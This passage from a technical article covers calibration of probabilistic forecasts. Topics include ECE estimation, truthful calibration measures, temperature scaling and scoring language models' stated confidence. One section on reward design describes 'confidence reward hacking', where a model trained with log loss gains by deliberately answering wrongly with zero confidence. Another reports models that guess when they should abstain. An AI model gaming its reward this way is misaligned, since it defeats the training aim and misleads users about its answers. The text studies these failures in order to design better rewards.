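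| B | 0% / 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| B after correction | 10% / 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The town's enthusiast | 0% / 90% | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.255 |

B's knowledge is worth 0.04 and the exaggeration costs 0.01. The enthusiast has exactly the same knowledge and wastes more than twice its value.

The name "reliability" is misleading because the term measures a lack of reliability, so a reliable forecaster scores 0. Resolution is also easy to confuse with sharpness, which depends only on the forecasts. B's forecasts have a variance of 0.09 around the base rate, but the corresponding outcome frequencies have a variance of only 0.04, and only the variance of the frequencies counts as resolution and improves the Brier score.

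Log loss and the other strictly proper losses split in the same way, as Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). Let H be the entropy of the loss and d(p, q) the excess loss from reporting q when the probability is p. Then

expected loss = average d(r, q) − average d(r, r̄) + H(r̄).

Under log loss, the uncertainty is 0.611 and B's resolution is 0.102. B's reliability term is infinite, because B gave 0% to events that sometimes happened. If B had said 1% instead, the reliability term would be 0.082 and the total 0.592, which is better than A's 0.611. If B had said 0.1%, the total would be 0.703, which is worse than A's. How much miscalibration matters therefore depends on the loss, even though every proper loss has the same three parts.

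Bröcker also proves that replacing each forecast with how often the event happens when that forecast is given produces the best average score possible using only the information in those forecasts. For B, that means saying 10% and 50%. He also warns that a forecaster who knows everything another knows can still score worse because of miscalibration, as in the comparison of the enthusiast with A.

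### From a reliability diagram to a significance test

A and B use only a few round numbers, but most models almost never give the same probability twice, so an examiner has to group similar forecasts. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training the model or adjusting its probabilities.
2. Sort the forecasts into M bins. Equal-width bins cut the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of cases, which helps when a classifier puts most of its forecasts close to 0 or 1.
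3. Find the mean forecast and the frequency of the event in each bin, and plot frequency against forecast. This plot is a reliability diagram. Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal, and a point below it marks a bin where the event happened less often than forecast.
4. Calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE.
5. Put uncertainty intervals around the frequencies and around the ECE.
6. Test whether a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly have produced so large an ECE.

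If bin m holds n_m of the N cases, with mean forecast c_m and observed frequency f_m, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |f_m − c_m|.

Some authors square the gaps instead, which gives Murphy's reliability term for binned forecasts. As Hoarau explains in *Can We Trust Our Models?* (2026), the binned estimate converges to the true calibration error as the numbers of cases and bins both grow, provided the frequency changes smoothly with the forecast and each bin keeps plenty of cases.

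Suppose B makes 1,000 forecasts, and the event happens in 50 of the 500 low-risk cases and 250 of the 500 high-risk ones. The ECE is 0.1. The 95% intervals are about 7% to 13% for the low-risk frequency and 46% to 54% for the high-risk frequency, and neither contains B's forecast for that group.

To test calibration, we assume the forecasts are exactly right, draw a random outcome for each case using its forecast probability, and calculate the ECE. We repeat this a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of simulated ECEs at least as large as the real one. In B's case, a single event among the low-risk cases would have been enough to reject perfect calibration, because B gave them a probability of zero. The high-risk forecasts fail too. A true rate of 60% would give about 300 events, with a standard deviation of 11, but there were only 250.

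A high p-value doesn't establish calibration, because a small test set may not reveal even a large error. If the test set is huge, a low p-value may reflect an error too small to matter. Reports should therefore give the ECE and its interval alongside the p-value.

When cases are resampled with replacement to get a confidence interval for the ECE, each resample adds noise, which inflates the ECE. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead starts from an estimate of the squared calibration error that corrects for this inflation. Its method also allows for the fact that the estimate behaves differently when the true error is close to zero. In numerical experiments, the intervals were valid and the method had more statistical power than the resampling methods it was compared with.

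### Bins and small samples

If all 1,000 of B's cases are in one bin, the mean forecast and the frequency of the event are both 30%, so B's ECE is 0. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so an ECE from a few wide bins can be low even when a model is seriously miscalibrated.

Narrow bins can instead make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 forecasts, all close to 30%, chance alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.037 with ten equal-mass bins and about 0.11 with a hundred bins of ten cases each. The second figure is worse than B's. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so they don't cancel across bins. The same noise raises the estimated resolution, so a model tested on few cases may look both less calibrated and better informed than it is.

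The number of bins can reverse a comparison. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured many versions of one small image classifier, trained on different subsets of the CIFAR-100 photographs. As predictive quality improved, calibration error rose with one choice of bin number and fell with the other, where the choices were 5 and 2,000. A published ECE therefore means little without its number of bins. An examiner should fix that number before looking at the results, then check whether the conclusion holds with a few others.

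Squaring the gaps makes the small-sample bias easy to remove. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the frequency, so one subtracts an estimate of that variance:

(f_m − c_m)² − f_m(1 − f_m)/(n_m − 1).

Averaging over the bins gives the debiased estimator. It can be slightly negative, which means the data show no miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar et al., 2019) analyses this estimator. When a rough estimate is enough, its error is proportional to √M/N, compared with M/N for the uncorrected version, a tenfold improvement with 100 bins. Debiasing does not correct for errors that cancel within a bin.

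### Estimators without bins

One alternative sorts the cases by forecast and multiplies the errors of neighbours. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, define

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − q_i)(y_{i+1} − q_{i+1}),

where the cases run from the lowest forecast to the highest. Neighbours have almost the same forecast and independent outcomes. If the model is calibrated, each error averages zero and so does the product. In B's low-risk cases the errors average +0.1, and in the high-risk cases −0.1. Both give products that average 0.01, which is B's reliability term (with ties put in random order).

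On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n. Here n is the number of cases, and V is the total amount by which the gap between frequency and forecast rises and falls as the forecast goes from 0 to 1. For V = 1 and 1,000 cases, the shortfall is at most 0.002. In simulations and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, rankECE was closer to the true squared calibration error than the binned version was.

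The condition on V is unavoidable. If all of a model's forecasts are close to 50% and no two are identical, the data would look the same in two possible worlds, because no forecast ever recurs. In one, every case is a fair coin toss. In the other, distant decimal places of the forecast determine each outcome. The squared calibration error is 0 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, so any estimator's average must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them, however much data there is. Chatterjee and Barber give the general bound as c(1 − c)/2 for a model whose forecasts cover some interval around c. Certifying a low ECE therefore requires an assumption about smoothness, unless the model gives only a limited set of values. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) concludes that no method can guarantee a low ECE for an ordinary logistic regression, whose forecasts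 vary continuously.

Chatterjee and Barber also turn rankECE into a test of perfect calibration that is valid at any sample size. For 10,000 forecasts near 30%, it rejects at the 5% level when rankECE exceeds 0.0083, which would take a steady error of about 9 points. Their large-sample test is less conservative, and a normal approximation puts its threshold near 0.0035, or about 6 points. Comparing the mean forecast with the overall frequency would reveal a steady error of 1 point on the same data. That comparison would miss B entirely, so it makes sense to run both.

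Kernel estimators use all pairs of cases, not just neighbours. They multiply the errors of the two cases in each pair and average these products, giving more weight to pairs with similar forecasts. Instead of a bin width, the user has to choose how quickly the weight falls as the forecasts get further apart.

Smooth calibration error addresses a different weakness of the ECE, which can jump when forecasts barely change. If a model says 49.9% for events that never happen and 50.1% for events that always do, its ECE is about 0.5. Rounding both forecasts to 50% reduces the ECE to 0. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that can be obtained by multiplying each error by a weight that depends on the forecast. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and any two can differ by no more than their forecasts do. Forecasts 0.002 apart therefore have almost equal weights, so the model's smooth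 error is only 0.0005 before rounding, compared with 0.03 for B.

### Errors that an average hides

A classifier with many classes can be calibrated in several senses. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 60% probability of a harmless rash, 30% of eczema and 10% of skin cancer, while the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%. Its top class is right 60% of the time, as stated, so its top-class calibration is perfect, even though its probability for skin cancer is a third of the true frequency. Most published ECEs measure top-class calibration.

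Classwise calibration would expose the problem, because it compares forecast and frequency for each class separately. Full calibration is stricter, requiring the right frequencies among all cases that received the same complete list of probabilities. Binning can't test this for more than a handful of classes, because the number of bins needed soon outgrows any data set. Classwise error is a reasonable compromise when people act on probabilities other than the largest.

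Calibration can also fail within groups that the forecasts don't distinguish. A is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 points in every case. If the high-risk cases were one hospital's patients and the low-risk cases another's, both hospitals would get useless forecasts from a model with an ECE of 0. Measuring calibration separately in each group that matters would reveal the problem. Multicalibration requires small calibration errors in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. Small groups give noisy estimates, and testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a test at the 5% level in each, a perfectly calibrated model has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

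### Coverage tests for numerical forecasts

If the outcome is a number, an examiner can check how often it falls inside the model's stated intervals. A model's 90% intervals should contain 90% of the outcomes. In 400 independent cases, the standard deviation of this share is 1.5 percentage points, so a result between 87% and 93% is consistent with good calibration.

In Gneiting and Raftery's air-pressure study, the typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread. If the errors and the forecasts had all followed bell curves with widths in that ratio, the 90% intervals would have contained about 71% of the observations, and the 50% intervals about 34%.

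The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks all intervals together. It is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the temperature turns out to be at the forecast's 20th percentile, the PIT is 0.2. Under calibrated forecasts a fifth of the observations lie below the 20th percentile, a half below the 50th, and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram of them reveals the type of error:

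- A U shape means that too many observations fall in the tails, so the forecasts are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A slope means that they are too high or too low. If most PIT values are near 0, the forecasts are too high.

For counts and other discrete outcomes, F jumps at each possible value, so the examiner has to draw the PIT at random from within the jump. Otherwise even a perfect forecast gives an uneven histogram.

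A flat histogram is weak evidence of calibration, as Gneiting and colleagues' simulation of four forecasters showed. The histogram pools every case, so it can look flat over the year even if forecasts are too narrow in winter and too wide in summer. Separate histograms by season, or by the width of the forecast, can reveal such errors. Coverage is even easier to game. A forecaster can get 90% coverage with useless forecasts by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and a single point on the tenth. The interval score prevents this by adding the width of a 90% interval to 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. This is a proper loss, so forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting their own 5th and 95th percentiles.

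### Why calibration error makes a bad target

Anyone who knows the base rate can get a calibration error of 0 by forecasting it every day, so the ECE cannot replace a proper loss. On finite data, an honest forecaster can even get a higher ECE than one who does this. Over 1,000 days, an honest barometer reader, who says 10% on some days and 50% on the others, has an expected ECE of about 0.014 from chance alone. A, who says 30% every day, gets about 0.012, because one large group has less sampling noise than two smaller ones.

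The gap widens when every forecast is different. If each distinct value counts as its own group, the ECE becomes the average of |q − y|, the absolute error that failed the properness check. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an example where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Over 1,000 cases, a forecaster who reports them exactly has an expected ECE of 0.48, while one who always says 50% has an expected ECE of 0.013. The paper also proves that replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average never increases the error measured by the ECE, smooth calibration error or the other measures then in use, whatever the outcomes.

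A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this property for forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast. Its example repeats a block of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens, and one that always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the tosses probably won't have split exactly evenly, so the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.013 on average. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss, then says 50% again for the impossible event if the coin landed heads, or for the certain event if it landed tails. Exactly half of the events forecast at 50% then happen, which brings the ECE down to 0. Misreporting therefore gives a lower expected ECE than honesty,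 so ECE is not truthful.

This trick doesn't work on proper losses, but they don't measure calibration, because they don't approach zero for calibrated forecasts. A's Brier score, for example, stays at 0.21. Haghtalab and colleagues propose calculating the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events, averaged over all possible subsets. A forecaster can't cancel past errors precisely without knowing which ones will count. Honest forecasts then have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

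Exact truthfulness is possible for a fixed test set, where no one sees outcomes along the way. Hartline and colleagues choose a random threshold between 0 and 1, split the forecasts into those below it and the rest, then add up the errors q − y in each part and square each total. The averaged two-bin error is the sum of the two squares divided by T², where T is the number of cases, averaged over all thresholds. Ordinary binned measures divide each bin's squared total by the size of the bin, which favours forecasters who lump cases together. Without that division, the expected value is a penalty for bias plus (1/T²) Σ p(1 − p), where the p are the true probabilities. A forecaster's reports can't change the second term, so the best policy is to have no bias. In random samples of 1,000 cases, the honest barometer reader has an expected error of 0.00017 and A has 0.00021. B's expected error stays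 above 0.003 no matter how many cases there are.

Lu and colleagues extend the method to several classes. Classwise error needs only the same squared totals for each class. Top-class error needs a small correction, because a forecaster can change which class is on top and therefore which prediction is scored. Adding the share of wrong top classes, divided by the number of cases, restores the incentive to report honestly. In their CIFAR-100 comparison, both corrected measures showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

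Calibration is harder to measure truthfully when forecasts are made in sequence. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure for such forecasts can be exactly truthful while also telling calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads for each of ten fair coin tosses, all ten land tails, and the next ten events are certain to happen. The honest record then has ten 50% forecasts, none of which came true. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the certain events ends up with 20 such forecasts, half of which came true. A measure that ignores the order of events and gives better scores to records that look calibrated must score the dishonest record better. The full proof also covers measures that take order into account. Such runs of bad luck are rare, so the possible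 gain from dishonesty is tiny. A measure that combines smooth calibration error, less an allowance for noise, with a small multiple of the Brier score is extremely close to truthful over long sequences.

The impossibility result doesn't normally affect someone testing a trained model, because their test set is fixed. The practical danger is that choosing the model or training run with the lowest ECE can unintentionally favour vaguer forecasts. The choice should be based on a proper loss, and calibration error can then help explain why the chosen one scored best.

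### What miscalibration costs a decision maker

The resident in the earlier example puts out sandbags when the forecast chance of a flood exceeds a threshold c. The loss is c if the resident puts out sandbags and no flood comes, and 1 − c if a flood comes and there are no sandbags. With c = 0.3, following B's forecasts gives an average loss of 0.11 per day, while following A's gives 0.21, although A is calibrated and B is not. B's errors never move a forecast across this threshold, so they don't change what the resident does. A resident with c = 0.55 puts out sandbags when B forecasts 60%, but the true chance on those days is 50%, so the expected loss is 0.05 higher per day than it would be without sandbags.

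Economists call the avoidable part of the cost "swap regret", the amount a person could have saved by following a rule such as "whenever I would put out sandbags, stay indoors instead". *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that it equals the gain from recalibrating the forecasts before acting on them. Forecasts are calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has swap regret, whatever that person's costs are. A passes this test because A's followers can't do better with the information A provides, although they still lose because A's forecasts lack resolution.

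*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) uses this idea to define calibration decision loss, the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. When this loss is low, nobody facing such a decision loses much by trusting the predictions. A low smooth calibration error doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the earlier example is reversed, so that the model says 50.1% for events that never happen and 49.9% for events that always do. The smooth error is still only 0.0005, but anyone who acts only when the probability is above one half makes the wrong choice every time.

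Calibration decision loss can't be reliably estimated from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the example in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and reported exactly. Each forecast appears only once in any sample, so someone who knew the outcomes could choose the best action for every case. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 even with millions of cases, although the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

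There are two ways to keep hindsight from fitting noise. One is to limit the hindsight. The cutoff calibration error in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* is the largest net error over any single interval of forecasts, which can be estimated well from a sample. B's is 0.05. Bairaktari and colleagues object that limiting hindsight misses some kinds of miscalibration. They would rather change how people use forecasts. If users round each forecast before acting on it, many cases share the same value and hindsight can no longer fit the noise. Binned ECE already protects users who do this, but with 1,000 cases, the best balance between coarse rounding and noisy bins leaves an estimation error on the order of 0.1. Bairaktari and colleagues' own measure softens the edges of the bins and has a nearly optimal error rate. Rounding makes little difference to most users, since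 few decisions depend on whether a risk is 31% or 32%.

Protecting decision makers can conflict with rewarding honesty. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) find that U-calibration, which compares a user's losses with those from repeating the best single action every time, encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty. They prove that no measure for sequential forecasts can at once protect all users, give low errors to correct forecasts of fair coins, and be close to truthful in every situation. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random variation, which stops a forecaster from exploiting users who are exactly at a decision threshold. Real probabilities probably vary enough for this, so the conflict seems less serious in practice.

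### Are current classifiers calibrated?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident. Many later studies agreed, and it became common to assume that neural networks are overconfident. But in 2021, Minderer and colleagues showed that newer networks, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated.

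In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older network designs with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from roughly 2021 to 2023. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the newer networks tended to be underconfident, meaning their top class was right more often than its predicted probability implied. They were also less well calibrated than the older ones. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. These ECE values use 15 equal-mass bins and only the top class, but Hekler and colleagues report the same overall pattern with the Brier score, log loss and other versions of the ECE.

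They then tested the networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered images. The older networks became more overconfident as the damage increased. The newer ones also became less accurate, but their ECE fell. Damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly corrects a network that starts out underconfident. Someone looking only at ECE might conclude that the newer networks work better on damaged images than on unaltered ones.

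The ImageNet results didn't carry over to medicine. On four collections of X-ray, ultrasound, skin and retinal images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of their generation. General claims about which networks are calibrated are therefore of little use to a hospital, which needs to test networks on data from its own patients.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text, are underconfident if one computes probabilities from their raw similarity scores, which are nearly uniform across classes. Conventional classifiers, by contrast, typically become somewhat overconfident when the test images differ from the training images. Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers need separate tests.

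### Temperature scaling and its limits

Temperature scaling is the simplest common repair for miscalibration. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The engineer picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

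In Hekler and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut ECE on ordinary ImageNet images from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the older vision transformer. ConvNeXt was worse calibrated before scaling but slightly better afterwards. A poor ECE is therefore a minor drawback if labelled data are available to correct it. More flexible methods, which fit a rising curve from stated to corrected probability, reduced ECE further on these images, but they need more data. Recalibration methods that look successful when calibration is measured with a few bins have also sometimes looked worse when it is measured with more.

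Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can't always correct every forecast. Suppose B forecasts 1% and 60% for events whose true rates are 10% and 50%. The best temperature is about 2.1, which changes the forecasts to 10% and 55%. Getting from 60% to 50% would take an infinite temperature, which would turn every forecast into 50%. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the rescaled logit, so it can match both true rates exactly. If B forecasts 0% instead of 1%, neither method can change that forecast, because its logit is infinite.

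A temperature fitted on one kind of data may worsen calibration on another. On the two most severe levels of image damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. EVA was underconfident on the held-out images, so the fitted temperature made it more confident, and the damage then raised its confidence further relative to its accuracy. More elaborate methods failed in the same conditions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* instead adjusts the temperature of models such as CLIP on the new images, without labels, by matching their probabilities to those of a conventional classifier. If that classifier is overconfident on the new images, the adjusted model will probably inherit some of its overconfidence.

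Recalibrating forecasts cannot add information they lack. A forecasts 30% for every case, so any rule that uses only A's forecasts must assign every case the same probability, and the best one is 30%. To get from 0.21 to 0.17, A would have to learn to tell the two kinds of case apart.

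## Scoring the confidence that language models state

An image classifier gives a probability for every picture, whereas a language model replies in text. The reply can be an answer alone, "I don't know", or an answer with a stated confidence, such as 70%. Training encourages whichever of these replies the grading rewards, and most graders check only whether the answer is right.

### Penalties and guessing

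Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. (Higher scores are better in this section, except where a loss is named.) If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

If a wrong answer instead costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

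p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. At 60% the same sum gives −0.6, and abstaining is better.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.8 | at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
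| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

### The case against right-or-wrong benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models present as fact. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

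Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. According to Kalai et al., this doesn't happen reliably because developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores, and the benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

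*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

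School examiners have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. An evaluator can then vary t and check whether the model abstains at the right times, a property they call behavioral calibration. (Their 2025 version mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which the 2026 version corrects.)

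They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a safeguard in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the prompt didn't mention grading, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the prompt stated the grading rule, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the model never abstained and instead picked the better of its two answers.

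The experiment shows which scores would favour a safeguard, but not how much benchmark scores influence what companies train. The case for blaming the benchmarks depends most on that influence, which is plausible, since Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google publish results on many of the same tests.

### Replies

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to reward models, which are networks that score replies and that developers also use to train language models. If a reward model gives higher scores to long and confident replies, training against it encourages fabrication too, and regrading the benchmarks would not change that.

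Models may ignore a penalty even when the prompt states it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The models answered almost every question, even at penalties where they should have abstained on most. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

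Kalai and colleagues got a milder result. Their four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and Wang's questions were mostly harder. GPT-5-mini does respond to some instructions, because its abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four of Kalai's models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Stating the penalty exposes this overconfidence, which probably takes training to remove.

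Kalai et al. also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A patient who asks about a drug interaction doesn't say how sure the answer has to be. If the model attaches an honest probability to its answer, the patient or a doctor can apply their own threshold.

### What counts as a model's confidence

Stated confidence is the number a model writes in its reply, such as "80%". Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it generated them (a token is a word or part of one). Agreement is the share of repeated attempts at a question that give the same answer. Papers call all three "confidence", but their values can differ widely for the same model and question.

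Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement revealed uncertainty that none of the replies stated. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, but the correct answer is 1. At least five of those attempts must have given the same wrong answer, so repeated answers can agree substantially on an error.

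Token probability is also a flawed measure of confidence. A model may divide its probability among several phrasings of the same fact, which makes each phrasing look doubtful. A model that reasons before answering has usually reached its answer before writing it out, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

A proper loss can score any of these numbers, with the outcome coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The experiments below train stated confidence, the only one of these numbers that a user normally sees.

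### Correctness minus the Brier score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt many questions and making the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also ask the model to state a confidence q, and subtract the Brier score of q from the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

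A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

A model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honestly stated confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09, so better calibration cannot make up for choosing the less likely answer.

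The incentive to improve is weak on hard questions, though. Raising p from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. Under the correctness reward alone, either increase would add 0.10.

Kalai's penalties also lead to the RLCR reward, much as equal weights on the sandbag thresholds gave the Brier score. Suppose an examiner draws t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, gives 1 − t points for a right answer, deducts t points for a wrong one and gives zero for an abstention. This is the earlier penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t, so answering is still worthwhile only when p exceeds t. Now suppose the model states its confidence q once, and the examiner counts it as answering whenever t is below q. Averaged over t, a right answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one scores −q²/2. Doubling both gives the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally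 Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward this way.

### Why log loss fails in the same place

Log loss is strictly proper too, so it might seem to work equally well. The expected reward for an honest confidence would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.2 this is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 scores 0, because it correctly forecast that its answer was wrong. It therefore does better on average than a model that answers honestly whenever p is below about 0.65. The Brier score without the bonus for correctness has a similar flaw, because an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect score if the stated confidence is 0.

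Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and give a simple test for it in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the best expected reward under a proper reward has slope f(p) − g(p) in p. As confidence increases, f doesn't fall and g doesn't rise, so the slope is smallest at p = 0. A proper reward therefore rules out this hacking if, at almost no confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

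The RLCR reward only just passes the test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier score makes it fail, because a right answer with confidence 0 then earns −1. An honest attempt with a 0.2 probability of being right would earn −0.12 on average, less than the 0 for a wrong answer with confidence 0. Log loss also fails, because the penalty for a right answer with confidence 0 is infinite. It passes if the stated confidence is clipped to between 1% and 99%, but only if a right answer also earns a bonus of at least ln 99, about 4.6.

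Damani et al. prove their result for bounded proper losses, with a large enough bonus for correctness, but the loss does not have to be bounded. Tan and colleagues construct a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident error is unlimited, but right and wrong answers both receive 0 at zero confidence, so the reward passes the test. It penalizes overstatement more than understatement. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas each lowers it by 0.04 under the RLCR reward.

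### What happened in training

Damani et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that uncertainty would often be warranted. The other experiment used 15,000 problems from Big-Math. They tested each trained model on similar questions and on unfamiliar ones, such as trivia and graduate-level science. The calibration errors below are ECEs of stated confidence, computed with ten bins.

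| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

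Training on correctness alone seems to have taught the model to express certainty about everything. Its ECE and Brier score on HotpotQA were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as they would be for a model that always stated 100% confidence. ECE improved on similar questions only because accuracy did, and it got worse on unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed.

RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence, matching its average accuracy, would also have an ECE near 0, but its Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the RLCR model. The RLCR model therefore learned something about which answers were more likely to be wrong, but most of the improvement came from lowering its average confidence to the level of its accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE is still above 0.2, which is too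 high for its stated percentages to be reliable.

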